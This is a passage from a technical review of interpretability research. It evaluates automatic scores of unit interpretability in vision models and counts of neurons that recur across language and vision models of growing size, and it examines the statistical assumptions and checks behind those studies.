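It then turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how far a given difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋ moves the probability from 0.5. If q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak one, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4, then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1, and with α = 6.25 the probability is 0.87. The paper gives the constant as 0.16 but presumably divides by it, since multiplying cosines by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

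### How well the score matches people

Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5% of the units that people had rated, then compared the score with all the human ratings. The correlation across individual units was 0.80. They estimate that chance variation in the human ratings, each based on only about 30 answers, would alone limit the correlation to about 0.82.

The correlation between model averages was 0.98, but even a score that is inaccurate for single units can reproduce these averages. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with two older measures of similarity, the correlation across units fell to about 0.5 and 0.7, while the correlation between model averages stayed at 0.98 or higher.

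The best check of the score was to predict human results on new units. The researchers computed the score for every unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet seen, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each model. The highest averaged 0.99, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then recruited 236 people to do the task on these units, and the human scores were close to the predictions.

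This shows that the score can separate very clear units from very unclear ones. Small differences in score are less reliable, at least for a related measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored units by how similar their top images are, then showed people the images of two units at a time. People picked the higher-scoring set as more coherent 93.5% of the time when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

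### What 835 models showed

The 835 models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet again ranked first, this time with far more of its units included, so its first place in the human study wasn't just due to which layers the researchers had sampled.

Most of the difference between models came from their worst units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. In the models with the greatest spread, the scores formed two groups, one around the usual level and a smaller one just above 0.5, where the images give almost no clue to what the unit does. An average of 0.82 can therefore describe a model whose units are all slightly unclear or one with mostly clear units and a minority of nearly unintelligible ones. With 84 units per model, the size of such a minority would be hard to measure accurately.

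More accurate classifiers had lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The human study had found no such relation with natural images, probably because nine models are too few to show it. The result makes it less likely that better models automatically have clearer units, but it doesn't directly test the effect of scale. Accuracy depends on training data and methods as well as size, and the researchers compared the score with accuracy, image resolution, and the depth and width of layers, but not with the number of parameters. The 835 models also aren't independent, since many are versions of the same design with different training.

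Within models, scores started high in the earliest layers, fell, rose steadily through the middle and dropped again in the last tenth. The human study had found a significant relation with depth in only two of its nine models. Wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if width reduces superposition. The correlation with width was 0.94 for the layers that do most of the computation, but this figure comes from sorting the layers into five groups and correlating the group averages. Across individual layers it was only 0.26, so width accounts for about 7% of the variation, and some of that may be due to depth. The researchers take the link with width as a hint that widening a model would improve interpretability more than adding layers would.

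Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked the score of a ResNet-50 over 100 passes through its training data. Even before training, the score was above chance, apparently because many units responded to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score may mean that units respond to concepts that are harder to see, without being less selective. The network's size never changed, so the decline also shows that training alone can change the score by as much as the scores of many models differ from each other.

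### Every unit, seen through a few hundred images

Scoring every unit removes the sampling error that limited the human study. With about 84,000 units per model on average, a one-point difference between two models' averages is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers, and any unit whose activation hardly changed across ImageNet. These nearly constant units made up more than 5% of the total in 22 of the models. Some may be dead, but others could respond to something that ImageNet doesn't contain.

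A bigger limitation is that each unit's score depends on only 400 images, 200 from the top of its range and 200 from the bottom, or about 0.03% of the training set. If the top 200 images for ResNet-50's unit for snow and dog-like animals all show snow, people will find the unit easy to interpret and the formula will score it as easy, even though the unit also responds to dog-like animals.

A unit can get a high score even when its strongest responses are mixed. Suppose half of its top images show lamps and half show dogs. If the new image shows a dog, the chance that none of the nine reference images shows one is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so a person can nearly always find a match. With four equally common concepts, the chance of no match is about 7.5%, and someone who guessed in those cases would be right 96% of the time overall. The automatic score averages over all nine references, so it should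 penalise such mixtures more, but it doesn't require a single concept either. Both scores measure how predictable a unit's extreme responses are, which is not quite the same as selectivity.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme images in both studies. In the human study, they kept the same references but took the strongly activating new image from further down the unit's range, with the weakly activating one moved inwards to match:

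| Version | Rank of the strongly activating new image, out of 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| Easy | 181 to 200 |
| Medium (99th percentile) | about 12,800 |
| Hard (95th percentile) | about 64,000 |
| Very hard (85th percentile) | about 192,000 |

They ran these versions on ResNet-50 and on a ResNet-50 trained on web images. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest at the extreme didn't reliably stay easy at less extreme percentiles.

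The researchers considered whether this was unfair. If a unit had a separate cluster of very high activations, images from lower down might reflect a different behaviour that the references didn't show. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, and took this as a sign that the behaviour was similar throughout. But a smooth distribution can still contain several concepts. A unit that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs could easily produce one, because the activations for the two would overlap.

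The harder versions also disadvantage some selective units. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 training images each. If a unit responds only to one class, the image ranked 12,800th doesn't belong to that class, so people would have nothing to recognise. A selective unit can therefore look unclear when people see less extreme images, and a mixed unit can look clear when they see only the most extreme ones. Telling the two kinds of unit apart would require checking what the images in the middle of the range show.

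Zimmermann and colleagues used the automatic score to compare all 835 models again, this time with images from the 98th and 2nd percentiles. The models' averages fell below 0.80, which was roughly the lowest average on the easy version. GoogLeNet still scored highest among the models from the human study, but some others changed places. For example, ResNet-50 dropped below DenseNet-201. Comparisons between models with similar scores therefore depend on the choice of images, even when every unit is included.

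### Later challenges

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue that the task itself favours some models. A person who recognises what the weakly activating images have in common can pick the right answer by elimination, without understanding what activates the unit. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information. People should then have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

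In the human study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline, which put the transformer ahead, at roughly 26 points above baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This reversal depends on the method of correction. If people either know the answer or guess, and can know it independently from the strong set or by elimination, then the strong set gives them the answer in about 57% of trials for both models. ResNet-50's original three-point lead disappears under both corrections, and it was too small for the human study to establish.

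Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong image. People either clicked where they expected a unit to be active in a new image, or described in their own words what it responded to. The researchers tested sparse autoencoder units because they consider single neurons too polysemantic for a fair comparison. Across six vision transformers, they found no relation between how understandable the units were and how well the model performed. Four widely used general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored below an ordinary classifier of the same size. This supports the claim that better models don't automatically have clearer units, but only two of the six models differed mainly in size. The larger of the two scored higher on the clicking task (86 against 80.3) and about the same on how well descriptions fitted the images.

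*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that, among popular ImageNet models, the wider and more accurate ones tended to have more specialised and monosemantic units. The finding about width agrees with that of Zimmermann and colleagues, but the one about accuracy is nearly the opposite of theirs. One possible reason is that the SemanticLens analysis compares units with concepts that the researchers expect to matter for a class, so a unit devoted to one class scores well, while a simple colour detector scores just as well on the two-image task.

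An average over all units can also hide opposite trends. Dravid and colleagues had a language model judge the images. They found that as vision models got larger, neurons that recur across independently trained models became more monosemantic, while the rest became less so.

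## Counting neurons that recur across models of up to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues separated those two groups of neurons by comparing independently trained models, without using a list of concepts, human raters or an AI judge. They called the neurons that recur across models Rosetta neurons. A neuron that responds to French could plausibly appear in any large language model, while one that responds to a mix of French, chess terms and street names is more likely to be an accident of one model's training. If so, researchers can find selective neurons by looking for ones that recur, without knowing in advance what they respond to.

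The method comes from an earlier paper on vision models, *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023), which found matching neurons in networks with different designs and tasks, including image generators. The newer study examines how the number of such neurons changes with model size, in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to about 5 billion.

### Matching neurons between two models

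Dravid and colleagues ran Pythia-6.9B and Meta's OPT-6.7B on the same 10 million tokens from The Pile and recorded every neuron's activations. Each model has 524,288 neurons.

Two models may split the same text into different tokens, so their activations can't be compared token by token. The researchers keep only the token boundaries that both models share, measured in bytes of the original text, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between those boundaries. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able", they average the first model's activations on "un" and "believ". A neuron with an activation of 8 on "un" and 0 on "believ" would end up with 4, so the averaging slightly disadvantages neurons that respond to word fragments. For vision models, they resize each neuron's map of activations across the image to a common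 grid.

They then calculate the Pearson correlation for every pair of neurons, one from each model. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, that is about 275 billion pairs. Two neurons match only if they are mutual nearest neighbours, which means that each has its highest correlation with the other. Here is an invented example with three neurons per model:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
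| A2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.4** |

A1 matches B1, and A3 matches B3. A2 has no match because its best partner, B1, correlates more strongly with A1. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so A3 is included with a correlation of only 0.4, even though A2 is left out with 0.7. A Rosetta neuron therefore need not have a close copy in another model.

Matching neurons between two models of about 100 million parameters takes half an hour on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours. Matching two models of about 30 billion parameters takes 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the largest comparison costs less than $400, whereas Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 describing every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model. Matching is cheaper partly because it doesn't identify what the neurons respond to.

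The search covers every neuron, so it doesn't miss rare kinds as a small random sample would. But the neurons it finds aren't typical of the model, because the rule selects for similarity.

### How the count changes with model size

Dravid and colleagues matched 21 combinations of language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. Fourteen were pairs and seven were groups of three, always of similar size. They found that the number of Rosetta neurons, R, grows as a power of the number of neurons, N:

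R = c × N^a

The exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have 3.2 to 5 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total would be between a third and a half as large. If a model grew from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the number of Rosetta neurons would rise 7 to 15 times and their share would fall by a factor of 3 to 7. Vision models followed the same kind of law.

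Each fit uses few points. The Pythia–OPT series has six sizes and the OPT–Qwen series has five, but the Pythia–GPT-2 series has only three, and many different curves would fit three points closely. In the vision series, the larger image generators come from different families than the smaller ones, so design changes along with size. The evidence that the count grows more slowly than the number of neurons is stronger than the evidence that it follows a power law exactly.

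A stricter count gave less clear-cut results. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models that differed only in their random seeds, a setup they chose as the most favourable for finding shared neurons. Using 100 million tokens from The Pile, they measured each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other models. From each of these values, they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with any direction in a randomly rotated copy of one of that model's layers. They called the average difference across the four models the excess correlation, and counted a neuron as universal if this average was above 0.5.

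By this measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model were universal, or 1.3%. In a small GPT-2 model, the share was 4.16%, or about 1,530 of 36,864 neurons. The larger model therefore had slightly fewer universal neurons, whereas the power law predicts 1.6 to 2 times as many. The smallest Pythia model tested also has 36,864 neurons, but only 1.26% of them, about 460, were universal. Two models with the same number of neurons can thus differ by a factor of three, which is more than the law predicts between these two GPT-2 sizes. This comparison shows that a few models can easily give a misleading trend. It doesn't refute the law, which covers a much wider range of sizes.

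The counts also depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a similar measure on five small GPT-2 models and 5 million tokens of The Pile. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons counted as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

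Dravid and colleagues' rule has no such threshold, but they varied its strictness on one language series and one vision series. In the looser versions, two neurons match if each is among the other's k best partners. A larger k produced more matches, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1.

This check matters because models often contain near-duplicates. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes many groups of neurons that respond to the same word. If two models each have five neurons for "king", one-to-one matching might pair only some of them. A growing number of duplicates could then reduce the share of matched neurons even if just as many had counterparts. Allowing several partners should recover most of these pairs, but doing so hardly changed the exponents, so small groups of duplicates probably don't explain the shrinking share. Larger groups still could,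 because a small k would miss many of their pairs. The largest Pythia model may have such a group, since the small effect of disabling one French neuron suggests that it has dozens.

A shrinking share doesn't necessarily mean these neurons matter less. Nandan and colleagues report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed a model's predictions far more than setting all the other neurons to zero, although the others outnumber them by about 16 to 1. This result comes only from small models.

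### What the controls rule out

Without a minimum correlation, many neurons might match by chance. Suppose the correlations between two models with N neurons each were independent random numbers. Each pair of neurons would have about a 1 in 2N chance of being each other's best match, so about N/2 of the N² pairs would match by chance. For models the size of Pythia-6.9B, this would mean about 260,000 false matches.

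To test whether the matches were due to chance, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions of one model's activations, so that each correlation compared one neuron's response to a piece of text with another neuron's response to an unrelated piece. Each neuron kept the same set of activations. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number no longer rose steadily with model size. Real activations evidently don't behave like independent random numbers. This is likely because a few neurons with rare, enormous activations correlate best, by chance, with thousands of others, but each can be in only one match.

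They also ran the matching on untrained networks of different sizes and concluded that neither the design nor the larger number of candidates explains the growth in matches, so training must be responsible.

These controls don't show how close the matches are. Two neurons that are both slightly more active on computer code than on prose could be each other's best partner with a correlation of 0.1. Their similarity is real, so shuffling would destroy this match just as it destroys a match between two neurons that respond to French. Gurnee and colleagues' random rotation is a better test because it shows whether single neurons correspond more closely than arbitrary directions do. Repeating the size comparison with that baseline, or with several minimum correlations, would show whether the law also holds when only close matches are counted.

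Rosetta neurons appeared at many depths in both Pythia and OpenCLIP, a family of vision models. Some models had more of them in the early layers, but no single pattern held at every size.

DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels, is an exception to the law. Its Rosetta neurons don't increase steadily with model size, although those of its predecessor, DINOv2, do. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that encourages the model's internal representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this constraint changes how individual neurons are organised, but they did not test this by training the same model with and without it. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the learning rate alone changed how many concepts had their own neuron, so a change in training could plausibly break the trend. One can't assume that a new family of models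 will follow the law without measuring it.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the law with a simple mathematical model of superposition. In this model, a network with N neurons benefits from dedicating a neuron to each concept, but it has room to do so for only some concepts.

They rank the concepts by importance, meaning how much a clean representation of each one improves the network's predictions. The concept with rank r has importance

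w(r) = C × r^(−β), with β > 1.

If β is 2, the tenth concept is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each concept also has an isolation score s(r), which describes the neuron most dedicated to it. The score is the variance that the concept contributes to the neuron's activations, divided by the variance from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. A score of 3 means the concept accounts for three quarters of the variance, and a score of 0 means no neuron represents the concept in isolation.

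The benefit of isolating a concept is w(r) × log(1 + s(r)). The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the concept. If both the concept and the noise are normally distributed, measuring a concept of variance 1 reduces its variance to 1/(1 + s), and the gain in prediction is proportional to log(1 + s). Raising the score s from 0 to 1 therefore helps as much as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7.

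The scores must also fit within a budget:

s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + … ≤ κN

Each neuron has limited variance to share out, and the noise never falls below a fixed level, so total isolation can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The best allocation follows from a standard argument. A little more isolation for concept r raises the total benefit at the rate w(r)/(1 + s(r)). If this rate were higher for one concept than for another, moving some isolation to it would help. At the optimum, the rate must therefore equal the same constant λ for every concept that has any isolation:

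C × r^(−β) / (1 + s(r)) = λ

Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation runs out. Setting s(r₀) = 0 gives λ = C × r₀^(−β), and substituting this back gives

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for concepts up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest.

The budget determines r₀. Replacing the sum with an integral from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = [r₀^β − βr₀ + (β − 1)] / (β − 1).

When r₀ is large, the term r₀^β dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). A concept is detectable, meaning that it produces a match between models, if its isolation is at least some threshold τ. The number of detectable concepts is then

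R = r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β),

which is also proportional to N^(1/β). Because β is greater than 1, the count grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

Suppose β is 2 and the threshold is 3. Then (1 + 3)^(1/2) = 2, so half of the concepts up to rank r₀ are detectable, or 500 if r₀ is 1,000. With β = 2, the budget is (r₀ − 1)², so quadrupling the number of neurons raises r₀ to 1,999. This doubles the number of detectable concepts to about 1,000 but halves that number as a share of all neurons.

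| Rank of concept | Isolation with N neurons | Isolation with 4N neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 399 |
| 500 | 3 | 15 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 5.2 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.78 |

The concept at rank 800 crosses the threshold only in the larger network. Concepts that already had a dedicated neuron become better isolated, so the model also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as networks grow.

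If a concept has the same isolation s in two networks, and the rest of the two neurons' activity is unrelated, their activations have a correlation of s/(1 + s). An isolation threshold of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. The derivation requires a threshold above 1. This guarantees that two detectable concepts never share a neuron, because each would have to contribute more variance than the other.

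### What the model takes for granted

The slow growth depends on the model's central assumption, that importance follows a power law with β above 1. If β were below 1, the same calculation would make r₀ proportional to N, and the share of Rosetta neurons would stay constant. Nobody has measured β directly for these networks. An exponent of 0.5 implies that β is 2, and one of 0.7 implies about 1.4, but these values come from the counts that the model is meant to explain, so an independent estimate of how quickly the importance of concepts declines would be a much better test.

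The model also assumes that independently trained networks have the same concepts in the same order of importance. This is more reasonable for two networks trained on similar web text than for an image generator and an image classifier, which have different tasks. The model further assumes that concepts occur independently, and that whatever else is mixed into a neuron is unrelated between networks. But real concepts often occur together, as French text and French place names do, and two networks might well mix the same related concepts into a neuron. Those neurons would match without being dedicated to a single concept.

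The normal distribution describes a selective neuron poorly, because such a neuron is inactive on most text and very active on a little. Dravid and colleagues chose it because it gives a simple formula. A different distribution would change the benefit of isolation, but isolation would still be spread over many concepts as long as that benefit had diminishing returns.

Finally, the model assumes that training finds the best allocation. Dravid and colleagues leave it to later work to derive the law from how networks learn. The DINOv3 result suggests that this gap matters, because the model gives no reason to expect that a constraint on training could remove the trend.

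To check the derivation, the researchers generated artificial activations for pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons and values of β from 1.5 to 3, and applied the matching rule from the real experiments. The exponents were close to 1/β. This check is useful because the theory counts concepts above a fixed isolation, while the matching rule has no threshold, so the two could have given different results. But the researchers built the theory's isolation scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulation shows that matching can recover such a pattern and does not show that real networks have it.

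### How much the count depends on the data

Dravid and colleagues tested whether 10 million tokens are enough by varying the number from 1,000 to 100 million for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. Each time, they compared the Rosetta neurons with those from the next smaller sample. The two sets became more alike as the samples grew, and they settled on 10 million as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation.

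They tested only this one pair, so the result doesn't show that 10 million tokens work equally well at every model size. If larger models have more neurons for rare concepts, a fixed sample misses more of their matches. This would lower the count most in the largest models, so some of the fall in the share of Rosetta neurons would come from the sample rather than the models. Running the whole Pythia–OPT series with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens would reveal this bias, because the exponent would rise with sample size.

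For vision models, a test on a pair of small models varied the number of images from 1 to 50,000, and the set of matches had nearly stopped changing by 50,000. The images have to come from the generator, because its activations exist only while it is making an image. The vision models compared with it normally process real photographs, so generated images might produce different matches.

To estimate this effect, the researchers matched OpenCLIP and DINOv2, neither of which is a generator, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real one. The number of matches found with both sets, divided by the number found with either, was about 0.8. If the real images gave 1,000 matches, the generated ones would give about 930, of which about 860 would be the same and 70 would be new. About one in seven of the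 original matches would therefore be lost. The effect is modest, but the test used only small models, so it can't show whether the effect grows with model size.

There is no comparable test for text. Dravid and colleagues used The Pile for all their language-model matching. They used a separate collection of computer code only to test neurons they had already chosen with The Pile. Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues also relied on The Pile, so their results don't provide such a test either.

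The choice of corpus could greatly affect individual matches. Suppose one model has a neuron that is active on French and chemistry, another has a neuron that is active on French and chess, and each neuron is either fully active or inactive. In a corpus with 1% French and 0.1% each of chemistry and chess, their correlation is 0.91, and they look like two versions of a French neuron. If the corpus instead has 0.1% French and 1% each of chemistry and chess, their correlation is 0.08. By Dravid and colleagues' grouping, The Pile is 46% formal and scientific text, 34% general prose, 12% code, 4% conversation and 3% mathematics. A corpus of mostly conversation would weight the same neurons' activations differently and could pair the neurons differently.

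The effect on the exponent is harder to predict. A new corpus could replace many individual matches and still leave the count growing at the same rate, much as a larger k added matches without changing the exponent. The rate could also change if the matches that larger models add are mostly in subjects that The Pile covers unusually well. For now, the law describes the number of matching neurons on The Pile, and nobody knows whether the same neurons or the same exponent would appear on other text.

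A direct test would be to repeat the six Pythia–OPT comparisons on C4, the web collection on which van der Ben and colleagues found that their ranking of units changed. This would take at most 192 GPU-hours per model pair, or less than 1,200 in total. A test needing even less compute would use only The Pile, matching neurons between the same models once on its scientific text and once on its general prose, then counting the neuron pairs that appear in both.

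## Whether recurring neurons become more selective in larger models

Counting matches measures how many neurons two models share, but not how selective those neurons are. Dravid and colleagues claim that as models grow, Rosetta neurons become more selective, while the other neurons stay unselective or become less selective. They call this split the neuron polarization effect.

Dravid and colleagues' capacity model predicts that a larger network isolates its important concepts more cleanly, while its other neurons share a growing number of concepts without dedicated neurons. If β is 2, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the average isolation of the Rosetta neurons and halves the average for the rest. To test this, they measured selectivity from output weights in language models and with an AI judge in vision models.

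### Selectivity measured from output weights

A language model picks its next token by comparing its final list of numbers with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. An active neuron adds its output weights to that list. It therefore promotes tokens whose unembeddings point in a similar direction to its weights and suppresses tokens whose unembeddings point the opposite way. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues calculate the cosine between its output weights and the unembedding u_v of every token v:

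s_v = cos(w_out, u_v)

In Pythia, this gives about 50,000 numbers per neuron. The neuron's score is their excess kurtosis, where s̄ is their mean:

excess kurtosis = mean of (s_v − s̄)⁴ / [mean of (s_v − s̄)²]² − 3

The score is 0 for a normal distribution, which is roughly what random weights would produce. A few tokens far from the rest raise it quickly because deviations from the mean are raised to the fourth power. If the cosines follow a normal distribution except for 20 tokens that lie 10 of its standard deviations above the mean, the score is about 3.5. It is about 47 if those tokens lie 20 standard deviations above the mean, and about 113 if there is instead a single token 50 standard deviations away.

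The measure comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which used it to find neurons that affect a small, coherent set of tokens. One promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. Both score highly because the fourth power treats promotion and suppression the same way.

The measure needs no input text, so a neuron's score can't change with the corpus the way the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 did. The measure also doesn't use the activations that determine which neurons match. The corpus still matters indirectly, because Dravid and colleagues used The Pile to decide which neurons count as Rosetta neurons.

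Some evidence links high kurtosis to monosemanticity. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that earlier researchers had identified as promoting a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, so it is learned.

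This comparison supports the measure less than it seems to. Those neurons stood out partly because of the words they promote, so a measure based on promoted words is bound to agree to some extent. The result also doesn't show what most high-scoring neurons are like. If one neuron in 1,000 were of this kind and half of them were in the top tenth, they would make up only 0.5% of that tenth. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on what the promoted words mean. A neuron that promotes "Paris", "sodium" and "goalkeeper" can score as highly as one that promotes "Paris", "London" and "Rome".

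A neuron with a low score can still have a specific role. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that divide nearly the whole vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest. Such a neuron has a clear role, but no small set of tokens stands out. Other neurons act through another part of the model. One in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 has a smaller direct effect on the tokens than any other neuron, but it makes the model's predictions less certain through the normalization step just before the output. Another, in an early layer, can effectively switch off an attention head by directing the head's attention to the start of the text.

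Judging neurons by the tokens they promote probably misses the most in the early layers, where neurons mostly affect the output through later layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined the units of sparse autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a unit as semantic if the ten tokens most closely linked to it were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. Almost no units in the first layers qualified when judged by the tokens they promote, but over half did in the last layer. When units were judged by the tokens that activate them, many in the first layers qualified and almost none did after the first third of the model. Sparse autoencoder units are not neurons, but the same problem should apply to neurons. It could matter a lot for recurring neurons, since Nandan and colleagues found that those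 in the first layer of their small GPT-2 models had a disproportionate effect on the output.

### The trend in language models

Dravid and colleagues used the Pythia–OPT matches to separate Rosetta neurons from other neurons in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The mean excess kurtosis of the Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, mean excess kurtosis also rose for Rosetta neurons and stayed close to zero for the rest.

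Excess kurtosis can't fall below −2, so if a large group of neurons scored 10 or more, the others couldn't score low enough to cancel them out, and the mean would be well above zero. Because the mean is near zero, there can't be many unmatched neurons with a strong direct effect on a few tokens.

The rising mean is harder to interpret, since a small number of neurons could produce it. Suppose all the Rosetta neurons in a small model score 2, while in a large model 99% score 2 and 1% score 300. The mean would rise from 2 to about 5. Dravid and colleagues report only means, so their results don't rule this out. The median, or the share of neurons above a fixed score, would show whether the increase was limited to a few neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reported percentiles for each layer and used a cut-off of 10 for some of its analysis.

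The capacity model itself implies that a few neurons produce the rise. Take the least important concept that is still above the detection threshold τ. A concept at a fraction u of its rank has an isolation of

s = (1 + τ)/u^β − 1.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of neurons N, so with β = 2 and τ = 3, the median Rosetta neuron (u = 1/2) has an isolation of 15 in a network of any size. In the earlier example, in which the number of Rosetta neurons rose from 500 to about 1,000, their average isolation rises from about 2,000 to 4,000, entirely because of the most important concepts. Each existing Rosetta neuron becomes cleaner as the network grows, but new ones keep joining at the threshold, and these two changes cancel out in the median. The prediction that Rosetta neurons become more selective therefore applies only to their average, not to a typical Rosetta neuron.

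Kurtosis also depends on the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d, so tokens unrelated to a neuron cluster more tightly around zero in a wider model. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with 20 related tokens in both the smallest and the largest Pythia model in this comparison:

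| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 5,120 |
| Typical cosine with an unrelated token | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Distance of the 20 related tokens, in standard deviations | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Excess kurtosis | 1.7 | about 60 |

The score rises 35-fold even though the neuron points towards its 20 tokens exactly as closely as before. A neuron with no related tokens would have a score near zero in both models. Greater width alone could therefore produce the same pattern as the polarization effect.

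The true effect could be much smaller, because real unembeddings are not random directions and a neuron's cosines with its related tokens may also shrink as models get wider. The neuron in the wider model is arguably more selective, since it affects unrelated tokens less, but that would be a benefit of having more dimensions and wouldn't mean that the neuron had become more dedicated to its concept. Reporting the largest cosines alongside the kurtosis would help to separate these possibilities.

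The mean would also rise if matches merely shifted towards later layers as models grew. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that neurons that promote a small set of tokens become common after about the middle of the model, and that neurons that suppress tokens predominate near the end. Such a shift probably isn't the main cause in Pythia, because the matches in its 6.9-billion-parameter model are concentrated in early layers. Comparing neurons at the same relative depth would settle the question.

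### GPT-5.4 as a judge of vision neurons

Vision models have no vocabulary to compare neurons with, so Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make yes-or-no judgments about each neuron's top 20 images. To find those images, they ran 50,000 generated images through each of five OpenCLIP models. At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five separate sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons.

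The share of Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share among other neurons fell. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the image generators matched with it. These two results are not fully independent, because the Rosetta neurons in both were identified by matching DINOv2's neurons with the generators' neurons. With 500 neurons per group, the sampling error on each share is at most about 4 percentage points.

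The prompt uses a fairly lenient criterion. It instructs GPT-5.4 to accept a shared texture, colour or shape even if the objects differ or the pattern is hard to name. This probably raises the share of neurons that pass, but the criterion is the same for both groups and every model size.

To check whether GPT-5.4 can interpret the images, the researchers had it predict activations for random neurons in the smallest OpenCLIP model. GPT-5.4 saw each neuron's top 20 images, then had to pick the five next most activating images from a set of ten. The other five came at random from the lower half of the neuron's activation range. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.70.

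This shows that GPT-5.4 can find patterns that extend to new images, but it doesn't test the yes-or-no verdict. As in the two-image task, a neuron that responds to both lamps and dogs could score well despite being polysemantic. A more direct check would compare GPT-5.4's verdicts with people's on the same neurons, in models of more than one size.

Mistakes that occur at the same rate in every model would make the trend look smaller than it is. If GPT-5.4 labeled 90% of monosemantic neurons and 10% of the others as monosemantic, a real rise in the monosemantic share from 60% to 90% would appear as a rise from 58% to 82%. Its mistakes could create a false trend only if their rate changed with model size. That might happen because the largest OpenCLIP models are matched with different image generators than the smaller ones, and clearer images could be easier to judge. But clearer images should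 also make unmatched neurons easier to judge, and the share of those judged monosemantic fell.

Showing GPT-5.4 more images lowered the share of neurons that passed, both among Rosetta neurons and among the rest, but the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. The shares began to level off at around 20 images. The gap is therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages, which depend on an arbitrary choice of how many images to show.

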